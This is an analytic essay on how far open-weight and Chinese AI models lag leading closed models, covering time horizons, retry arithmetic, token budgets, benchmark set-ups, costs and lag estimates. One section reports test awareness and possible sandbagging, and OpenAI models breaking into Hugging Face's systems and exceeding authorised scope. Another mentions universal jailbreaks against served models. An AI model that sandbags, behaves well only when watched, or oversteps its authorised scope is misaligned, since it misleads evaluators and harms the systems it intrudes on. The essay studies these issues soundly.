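Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from the same month, had a horizon of just under one hour on the older suite, compared with nearly three hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and nearly five for Opus 4.5. This was close to where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been nine months earlier. METR ran Kimi K2 Thinking through an outside hosting company, which may have lowered its score.

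Epoch's general index uses METR's time horizons as one of its benchmarks, so the two measures are not fully independent. When they rank developers in the same order, a small part of that agreement comes from the shared data.

### Missing results and uncertain ones

METR's list of updates through May 2026 includes no Chinese model after Kimi K2 Thinking, no xAI model after Grok 4, and no Meta model at all. Among these developers and Google, Google has the most recent entry, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which METR added in April 2026. METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited staff, and for open-weight models it must find a reliable hosting company that won't keep its private tasks.

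The order of the leading developers is uncertain even where METR has measured their models. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and about six and a half for GPT-5.2. But Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. That interval includes GPT-5.2's estimate, so these figures can't establish that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI.

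Human completion times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times could raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift most models' horizons in the same direction, so it would affect the estimated hours more than how developers rank.

Ratios between time horizons can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. DeepSeek-R1-0528's horizon was about six times Qwen2.5-72B's, but that difference falls almost entirely within the range where difficulty barely changes. The threefold difference between o3 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 lies above that range and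 probably reflects a larger gap in ability.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research skills as getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models that look very autonomous on checkable software tasks may therefore still need people to choose what is worth doing.

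METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the deepest recent study of autonomous AI research, but it covers only one developer. METR drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. Outsiders therefore can't use the study to rank Anthropic against OpenAI or Google.

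The success rate on AISI's tests of whether models can copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but AISI doesn't break these results down by developer. Cyber ranges also require models to work for a long time without help, though a model can fail them just because it lacks hacking skill.

### Whether a weaker model can catch up by trying again

Some people argue that time horizons exaggerate the American lead, because a cheaper Chinese model can simply try each task several times. If a model succeeds on one attempt with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

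1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This looks easy on METR's 2025 figures. DeepSeek-R1-0528's curve predicts a success rate of about 33% on 92-minute tasks, the length at which o3 succeeds half the time. Two attempts would raise that to 55% (1 − 0.67²), slightly above o3's rate for one attempt. Two attempts would also be enough to match o3's 80% success rate on 20-minute tasks.

The calculation fails if the same tasks defeat the model every time. That is what METR saw with GPT-5, which always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and never solved another third. Suppose that it solves the rest half the time. Extra attempts then help only with those tasks:

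| Attempts per task | Tasks solved if all attempts are independent | Tasks solved if a third are always solved and a third never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 67% |

In the last column, the model can't get past 67% no matter how many attempts it makes. The "never" tasks may include a few that it would solve once in a hundred attempts, so the true ceiling could be somewhat higher. In METR's task-by-task results, Kimi K2 Thinking similarly failed almost every time on tasks beyond a certain length, even ones that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could solve. Retrying could have made it more reliable on tasks it could sometimes solve, but probably wouldn't have closed the gap on the longest ones.

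A model that learned from its failures could do better than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported on a benchmark that tests for such learning by having models play the same complex board game repeatedly. Epoch found little evidence that they improved with experience.

Retrying also helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. If three independent attempts each have a 30% chance of success, at least one will succeed 66% of the time, but a user who can't tell which one worked and picks at random will still succeed only 30% of the time. METR's tasks are scored automatically, so they are unusually favourable to retrying.

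Beam's results on a DNA design task show how much a model's score can rise when a perfect judge picks its best attempt. Beam averaged 27.9%, ranking eleventh of 13 open-weight models. When Reflection AI counted only each model's best of three attempts at each target, Beam scored 51.6% and rose to fifth. Someone without the graders' scores would have had to choose among the three designs without knowing which had scored best.

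The stronger model can also make repeated attempts. Under the independence formula, o3 would have a 75% chance of completing a 92-minute task in two attempts. DeepSeek-R1-0528 would need four attempts to match that, compared with two to match a single o3 attempt. Whether the weaker model is better value then depends on its price per attempt and the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker can test exploit after exploit on a private copy of the target software and will know at once when one works. In a laboratory, each failed attempt uses up time and materials, and may not reveal which step went wrong.

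## From one tested model to what a developer can do

Evaluators decide which tools a model gets and how much computing power it can use on a task, for example by letting it retry. They can test only the models that a developer lets them use. All three factors can make a score differ from what the developer could achieve with its best model. How much harm other people could do with a model depends on its price, who can get access to it and how well its safeguards work.

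### Token budgets

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 at two token budgets. With 2 million tokens, GLM-5.2 scored 36.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.4%. With 50 million tokens, the scores were 76.2% and 88.1%. The gap shrank from 18.8 percentage points to 11.9, so GLM-5.2 seems to have made up more than a third of the distance. The odds of success show almost no catching up:

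| Token budget | GLM-5.2's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's odds divided by GLM-5.2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.58 to 1 | 1.24 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 50 million | 3.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 2.3 |

The percentages moved closer together because GPT-5.5 was nearing 100%. The odds are approximate, but they give no reason to think a large budget favours GLM-5.2.

The token budget mattered more than the choice of model. Raising it 25-fold multiplied each model's odds by 5.5 to 6, while switching from GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.5 only about doubled them. If the odds rise by the same factor each time the budget doubles, GLM-5.2 would need about 8.5 million tokens to match GPT-5.5's score with 2 million. A table that mixes results from different budgets could therefore rank the weaker model first.

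Giving every model the same budget avoids this problem, and the models' ranking then seems fairly stable. AISI first allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on 70 narrow cyber tasks. When it later allowed 50 million tokens per task and used all 96 tasks in its collection, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. But a score from a small budget can greatly understate what a well-funded team would get out of a model.

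### ARC-AGI-3 and the test set-up

The tools and memory that evaluators give a model can change which developer appears to lead. A clear recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games run by the non-profit ARC Prize, though it doesn't test a dangerous skill. The games come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people.

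In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 swapped places depending on the set-up:

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The standard scores come from two reviews by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The other scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. That list evidently uses the adapted set-up for the leading models, because its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches GPT-6 Astra's score with that set-up.

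ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The standard set-up gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model must write notes to itself to remember anything. The adapted set-up lets the model use memory features designed by its own developer. For GPT-6 Astra, these features preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The model scored 99.9% with them, at a cost of about $19,000, and at most 62.7% without them, at a cost of about $26,000. The gap was even larger at low effort, 98.0% against 17.5%.

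OpenAI had found the cause in July, while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The set-up also deleted the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on its two memory features, Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

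This result was good evidence that the official set-up held OpenAI's model back, but much weaker evidence that the model was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's new score was higher than the official 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for Opus 5, but official scores come from a separate, partly private set of games. Sol had scored lower on those games than on the public ones (7.8% against 13.3%). If its new score fell in the same proportion, it would get about 22% on the official games and stay behind Opus 5. Opus 5 might also have done better with more memory.

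The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded by accepting general settings open to all of a developer's customers, but not set-ups made for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard and the adapted set-up. The standard score is better for comparing what models can do with the same simple tools, and the adapted score is closer to what a developer can get from its own model.

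Purpose-built tools can raise scores even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, with the same weights as when it scored 13.3%. When a game went badly, the researchers reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better score, which accounts for some of the gain. Chollet's rule would probably exclude their system, but attackers don't have to follow a benchmark's rules. A criminal group with good engineers can build tools for a single kind of target.

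Security tests show smaller effects of the same kind. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a set of 59 hacking challenges from the company Graphistry. GLM-5.2 solved 28, as many as some closed models in certain set-ups, while Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's own tools. In Semgrep's test of finding one type of flaw, GLM-5.2's F1 score was 39%, but a system Semgrep built for the purpose scored 53% to 61%.

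AISI thinks its tests understated open-weight models only slightly, which is plausible for tasks it has run on many models over several years. But ARC Prize's standard set-up also looked neutral until OpenAI examined how that set-up handled memory.

### Models that may recognise a test

A model could also deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, but it would have to recognise that it was in a test. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also did slightly worse on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz worries that sandbagging might be the reason. A small drop could just as easily be chance, and nobody has shown that the model held back. Still, if one developer's models recognise tests more often than another's, the same test could understate the two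 developers' capabilities by different amounts.

The problem also affects tests of how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking, so on this evidence the more capable model was less likely to cause such an incident. But a model that recognises the test might behave well only while it is being tested.

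### What a solved task costs

Attackers and defenders both have budgets, so the cheaper of two models can be more useful even if it is less capable. AISI compared the cost of narrow cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt:

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open | Closed cost divided by open cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
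| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

The two rows may cover different tasks, so they don't show that DeepSeek V4 Pro is 22 times cheaper than GLM-5.2 for the same work. They also exclude every task that either model sometimes failed. AISI calculated the costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

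If an attacker with a budget *B* pays *c* for each attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

expected successes = *Bp* / *c*

On the same budget, a cheaper model produces more successes than a more expensive one if its cost per attempt is lower by a larger factor than its success rate. At the per-task costs in the table, DeepSeek V4 Pro would produce more successes than Opus 4.5 on a group of targets if it succeeded more than one forty-fifth as often. On tasks that both models always solve, $1,000 pays for 80 solutions from Opus 4.5 and about 3,570 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 would need to succeed at least 40% as often as Opus 4.6 to match it.

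Cost therefore matters most to an attacker who has thousands of possible targets and doesn't care which ones they break into, such as a criminal looking for badly defended small businesses. It matters equally to a defender who wants to check a large amount of code for simple flaws.

Peak skill matters more to someone who wants to break into one particular bank. If the cheaper model has no chance of success there, more attempts won't help, and each failure may alert the bank's staff. An attacker who hopes for a large prize, such as a $50,000 ransom, also has little reason to accept a weaker model to save money. A 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a saving of up to about $84 per attempt.

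The savings from a lower price per token can also disappear if the cheaper model needs more tokens. By the earlier estimate from SaferAI's scores, GLM-5.2 needs about four times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 to match GPT-5.5's score at the smaller budget. Reaching that score with GLM-5.2 would be cheaper only if its tokens cost less than about a quarter as much as GPT-5.5's.

### Models that public leaderboards leave out

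A developer's best model may not be available to the public. Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally before giving it to selected partners on 7 April 2026, and released the public successor, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. During the nine weeks between those dates, anyone who judged Anthropic by its publicly available models was judging it by models weaker than its best.

The difference was large in the field that had led Anthropic to restrict the model. A public table that used Claude Opus 4.8, a newer and generally available model, to represent Anthropic would have understated Anthropic's ExploitBench score by about 19 points.

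Unreleased models distort the comparison between two developers only if one holds back more than the other. Let *h* be how far a developer's best internal model is ahead of its best public one on some test. Then

gap between the best models held = gap between the best public models + *h* for developer A − *h* for developer B

The last two terms cancel if they are equal, but the release delays that outsiders can see vary widely. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks. These delays don't include the time a developer spent using the model internally beforehand, which it may never disclose.

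OpenAI rates its models by the severity of the risks they could create. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, and called it the first model it was "deploying externally" to reach "High" for AI self-improvement. That wording allows for an internal model that reached that rating earlier, although it doesn't prove that one did. Other developers also have unreleased models, so a public table gives at most a lower limit on what each company has.

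### Held, served and downloadable

A developer's position in a race depends on whether one compares the models it holds, the models it serves to customers online, or the models it lets anyone download. A company can restrict a served model with safeguards and refuse some customers altogether. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

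Anthropic and Z.ai swapped places between these levels at the end of August 2026, just after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. The percentages are ExploitBench scores.

| Level | Anthropic | Z.ai | Who was ahead for writing exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held by the developer | Mythos 5, 78.0% | GLM-5.3, 54.4% | Anthropic |
| Served to the general public | Claude models with filters that block advanced attack requests | GLM-5.3 with weaker safeguards | Probably Z.ai |
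| Downloadable by anyone | None | GLM-5.3, 54.4% | Z.ai |

The first row gives only the best models known at the time. The order in the middle row is a judgement, because nobody seems to have measured how much exploit-writing help an ordinary customer could get from each company that week. Anthropic's later finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards were much weaker than Claude's supports putting Z.ai ahead. The order would be different for harmless work, because Claude Opus 5 was on general sale and led GLM-5.3 by three points on the August Intelligence Index.

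SaferAI's evaluation shows that two models with similar abilities can differ widely in how much they help someone plan an attack. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber skill to a model four months older. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks on offensive hacking or on biology that could be misused, while Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. SecureBio could leave refusals out of its biology scores because the models still answered some questions, but that method can't produce a meaningful capability score for a model that answers almost nothing.

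SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." This is right about members of the public with ordinary accounts, but less true of the developer's own staff or a government it works with, because they may be able to use the model without the public safeguards.

Safeguards on served models are far from perfect. According to The Next Web, the non-profit Far.ai tested two such models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, and discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred. A universal jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. But a company that controls access to its model can fix weaknesses it learns of, watch for misuse, ban the people responsible and withdraw the model.

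None of this works reliably once people run their own copies because, as CAISI notes, they can get around the safeguards. AISI adds that developers can no longer monitor the model or withdraw it permanently, because people can redistribute copies and run them on private systems. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can therefore use at least that level of capability from then on.

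Downloadable models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster: a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that quickly. A hospital's risk depends on what attackers can obtain and how soon it can repair its own systems, and neither argument depends on which company has the most capable model.

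## What it means to be some months behind

A hospital planning its security repairs wants to know how long it has before attackers can download a model as good as today's best. The closest published figures are estimates of lag, which ranged from about four to ten months in 2026. These estimates disagree less than that range suggests, because they cover different models and count the months differently.

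### Two ways to count the months

Suppose a model comes out on date *t* with a score of *s*, and *T*(*s*) is the first date on which any model had scored at least *s*. Then

lag = *t* − *T*(*s*)

Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's general index. The first model to score that high was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind.

The other way is to fit a straight line to the frontier's progress and use its slope to turn points into time:

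trend lag = points behind the leader / points the frontier gains per month

The frontier has gained about 14 points a year on Epoch's index since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, Kimi K3's 5.2-point gap behind the leader, Claude Fable 5, also works out to 4.4 months. The two methods agree here because the frontier happened to climb at its usual pace over that period.

They differ when progress is uneven. In an invented example, the frontier scores 100 in January and gains two points a month, reaching 104 in March and 110 in June. An open-weight model released in June scores 104.

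| Situation | Frontier | Open-weight model | Gap | Lag | Trend lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, after steady progress | 110 | 104, released in June | 6 points | 3 months | 3 months |
| July, after a sudden jump | 125 | The same model | 21 points | 3 months | 10.5 months |
| December, after no progress since June | 110 | 110, released in December | 0 points | 6 months | 0 months |

The jump more than triples the gap, but it doesn't change when the frontier first reached 104, so the lag stays at three months. After the plateau, the new open-weight model is as good as any in the world, yet its lag is six months because the frontier first reached that level in June.

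When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it was 7.5 points behind the leader on Epoch's index, and its lag was 5.0 months. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 10.7 points but did not change the lag.

The plateau came in 2025, when the frontier gained only 0.3 points between early August and mid-November. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2, just below the plateau, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0, just above it. They came out four days apart and differ by less than two points, but DeepSeek's lag was 8.5 months and Kimi's was 5.0. Epoch's 90% interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro runs from 147.5 to 151.2, and its lag would be about ten months at the bottom and five at the top. A single model's lag is therefore much less precise than it sounds.

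Measuring the lag from a trend line avoids these steps, but the result depends on the trend's slope. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A model that could handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader's would be 16 months behind on the first estimate and about nine on the second.

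The lag also depends on whether it is measured up to a model's release or up to today. When Kimi K2.6 was released, 5.0 months had passed since the frontier overtook its score. By 28 May, when it was still the best open-weight model, 6.3 months had passed.

### Eight points and four months

For its best-known estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last day on which the leading model had not been significantly better. That day was four months earlier on average. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, which Epoch compared to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

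That comparison looks odd at first because OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. Part of the explanation is that, in the data behind the estimate, GPT-5.4 Pro had come within half a point of GPT-5.5 seven weeks earlier. The frontier had therefore gained nearly eight points in just under seven months, which matches a rate of 14 points a year.

Most of the rest comes from how Epoch treats near-ties. It recalculated the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open-weight model that is probably a little worse can therefore count as caught up. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the lag grew from four months to six. Rounding and uneven progress could easily account for the remaining month.

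Six months is the better estimate of the age of the closed models that the best open models have matched. The four-month figure is a more cautious measure of how long the closed leaders have been *clearly* ahead.

The points are also hard to compare over time. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, which it compared to the difference between o3 and GPT-5. In the 2026 editions of the index, that difference is under three points. A change from 7 points to 8 therefore can't show that the gap grew by a point.

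### Timing every threshold on 17 benchmarks

*How far behind are open models*, the study that found longer lags on private benchmarks than on public ones, measures lag on each benchmark separately instead of using an index. The researchers took the scores mostly from Epoch's database and marked thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points. The lag at a threshold is the time between a closed model first crossing it and an open-weight model first doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. A pair of models counts only once per benchmark, however many thresholds it shares.

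Few benchmarks have been run on every important model, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether an untested model would probably have changed a gap substantially, and reject the gap if so. They then reviewed its judgements and overruled some, but only to restore gaps it had rejected. That left about 110 gaps. They dated each one by the open-weight model's release and drew separate smoothed curves through the public and private gaps.

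Both curves were lowest around DeepSeek-R1's release and have since risen to four to six months for public benchmarks and eight to ten months for private ones. Restricting the study to Chinese open-weight models changes the curves little after July 2024.

These gaps run longer than a lag as defined above because a model that leaps forward crosses several thresholds at once, and closed models may have crossed the lower ones long before. When a reader asked about DeepSeek V4 Pro getting a hypothetical official score of around 40% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the researchers agreed that it would produce gaps of about five months against models from November 2025 and eight or nine months against older ones. By the simple definition, V4 Pro's lag on that benchmark would be five months. This effect can't easily explain the difference between public and private benchmarks, though, since the researchers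 treated both the same way.

The quality of the scores is a bigger worry. Only six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private, had every model run by a single independent evaluator under comparable conditions. Luck matters too, because the first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored unusually well by chance. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross early by luck. The researchers suspect that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests, because developers train on the kinds of task that are easy to turn into benchmarks. They call this speculation, and their 17 benchmarks can't confirm or refute it.

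### Reconciling the estimates

The newest cyber estimate is from Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The table lists this estimate with the others.

| Source | Date | Open-weight models | Tests | Counting method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The best one on each day | General index | Daily average, near-ties count as caught up | 4 (6 without near-ties) |
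| CAISI | 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Suite covering five fields | Closest American model | About 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall suite; cyber tests | Closest American model | About 6 overall; 4 on cyber |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks; cyber ranges | Closest closed model | 4–7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Date when the closed frontier had the same score | 6–7 |
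| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | The first one over each threshold | 9 public benchmarks; 8 private | Time between closed and open crossings | 4–6 public; 8–10 private |

CAISI's estimate of eight months is longer than Epoch's four because CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro, which wasn't the best open-weight model on Epoch's index. That index puts V4 Pro just below GPT-5, the model CAISI also matched it to, and gives a lag of 8.5 months. The two also nearly agree on GLM-5.2, with CAISI estimating a lag of about six months and Epoch's index giving 6.9. This weakens The Decoder's suggestion that politics had shaped CAISI's estimate, at least about the length of the lag.

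GLM-5.2's lag ranged from four months to nearly seven, depending on the tests. Whether the lag is growing or shrinking also depends on the tests. AISI's internal evaluations had found a cyber lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has shrunk on its tests, but it has grown since DeepSeek-R1 on the 17 general benchmarks.

Barry's figure seems to show that open-weight models are further behind on cyber than on everything else, but the date from which the lag is counted may explain the difference. Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October compared GLM-5.3 with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Six to seven months before the newsletter was March or April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's launch on 14 August was January or February, before Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 was out.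 Counting from the newsletter fits better with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 writes exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. If so, GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind at launch, about the same as the general figure.

### Forecasting the next arrival

A lag can be measured only after somebody has caught up, so the longest lags may be missing from the data. The threshold study leaves out every lead that no open-weight model has closed yet, and it describes itself as backward-looking for this reason.

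AISI gave a similar warning about its own estimate, writing that the result was "not predictive of whether future open weight models will replicate" the large cyber advances of April 2026. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched had come out by February, before those advances.

Someone who ignored the warning would have predicted the timing fairly well. Adding four to seven months to Mythos Preview's limited release on 7 April gives a range from early August to early November. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, a little under five months after that release. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders had used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

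Two people had made dated statements in June:

- Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind, as Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported. Strait was describing a lag, but applied to Mythos Preview it points to September at the earliest, slightly later than what happened.
- Z.ai's chief executive told Elon Musk that GLM would reach "Mythos class" before the first quarter of 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*. If that meant Mythos Preview's skill at exploits, Z.ai got there about four months early. If it meant Mythos 5, GLM-5.3 was still more than 20 points short on ExploitBench.

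Later evidence supports the narrower version of the claim. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. There is less public evidence that GLM-5.3 has caught up in long network attacks.

One successful extrapolation is weak evidence, and people who have studied past catch-ups disagree about the pattern. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. They find that the time open models took to match an era's first leading closed model halved from each era to the next. That finding rests on only two halvings, and the researchers chose the models and benchmarks partly by taste. It is also compatible with the growing gap in the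 threshold study, because open models may be matching the first leading closed model of each era sooner while closed developers' newer models pull further ahead.

Epoch AI reported another jump at the frontier in November, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 174 on the general index, above the earlier trend. Ignoring small revisions to the index, Kimi K3 is now about 17 points behind instead of five. That gap equals 14 months of progress at the old rate, though K3's lag at release is still 4.4 months. None of these figures shows when an open-weight model will score 174.

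The same calculation that worked for Mythos Preview suggests that an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. This assumes that Astra's advance is no harder to copy than earlier ones and that whoever copies it will release the result. If other developers reduce their models' hacking ability before release, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight models could match Astra's overall score months before anyone can download one that is as good at attacking networks.

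## How to form beliefs about an AI race

Throughout 2026, politicians, executives and journalists used lag estimates and leaderboard ranks to argue about who was winning the AI race. They often drew conclusions about one skill from a measure of another.

### What people inferred from which measure

On 5 May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Mythos had found almost 300 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, where an earlier model had found about 20 (Fortune, 2026). He estimated that other AI companies were about three months behind Anthropic and Chinese models six to 12 months behind, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* quotes his conclusion that "we have roughly that amount of time to fix all these vulnerabilities".

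Even if the lag was right, less time than that remained, because part of it had already passed:

time left = lag − time since the leader reached that level

Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to its partners four weeks before Amodei spoke, so a six-month lag left about five months for repairs. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, just under four months after he spoke. That model wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. A company that had planned to finish its repairs by early November would have been two months late.

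Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* described Amodei's estimate as one about the most dangerous cyber skills. It then noted that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the best American models "in key benchmarks", and took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But the benchmarks that put Kimi K3 near the top mostly covered office work, coding and general knowledge, so they couldn't show that Amodei was wrong about hacking. A week later, the joint British and American test found Kimi K3 well behind.

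In June, an Axios *Behind the Curtain* article about cyber threats had used GLM-5.2's rankings on the Artificial Analysis and Arena leaderboards in a similar way. It contrasted the model's rise with President Trump's remark that "we're beating China by a lot". The rise doesn't contradict the remark, because a large lead can be shrinking.

Others used an overall lag to estimate how long defenders had. Defence Matters reported one commentator's argument that Chinese models were only about seven months behind, which would leave Washington little time to strengthen banks, hospitals and energy systems. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited the same figure in testimony to Congress as Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023. A three-year average across general benchmarks is a rough guide to one new skill, though in this case it overestimated the lag in writing exploits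 by only about two months.

Chinese commentary also read too much into general benchmarks. In September, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carried a translation of a report by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, under a headline that called it a rare admission by American hawks of losing ground on two fronts. Its first summary point cites software tests to place China's military AI close to the American frontier. On one of these tests, Terminal-Bench 2.0, GLM-5 scored 56.2%, GPT-5.2 54% and Claude Opus 4.6 65%. Software skill helps with analysing intelligence, but these tests didn't measure performance in military work. The translated report also describes Chinese models as weaker at cyber attack and needing human guidance on complex, multi-step exploits.

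Two US House committees, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, started from better evidence. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes their joint report of 20 November on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees wrote that the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas of national security, particularly cyber. They cited Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview after five months, and CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

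Those tests measure the relevant skill directly, but five months is barely shorter than six, and the match with Mythos Preview concerns exploits rather than national security in general. The Select Committee had also abandoned the assumption long before. Its earlier report on DeepSeek put the American lead closer to three months than 18, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*.

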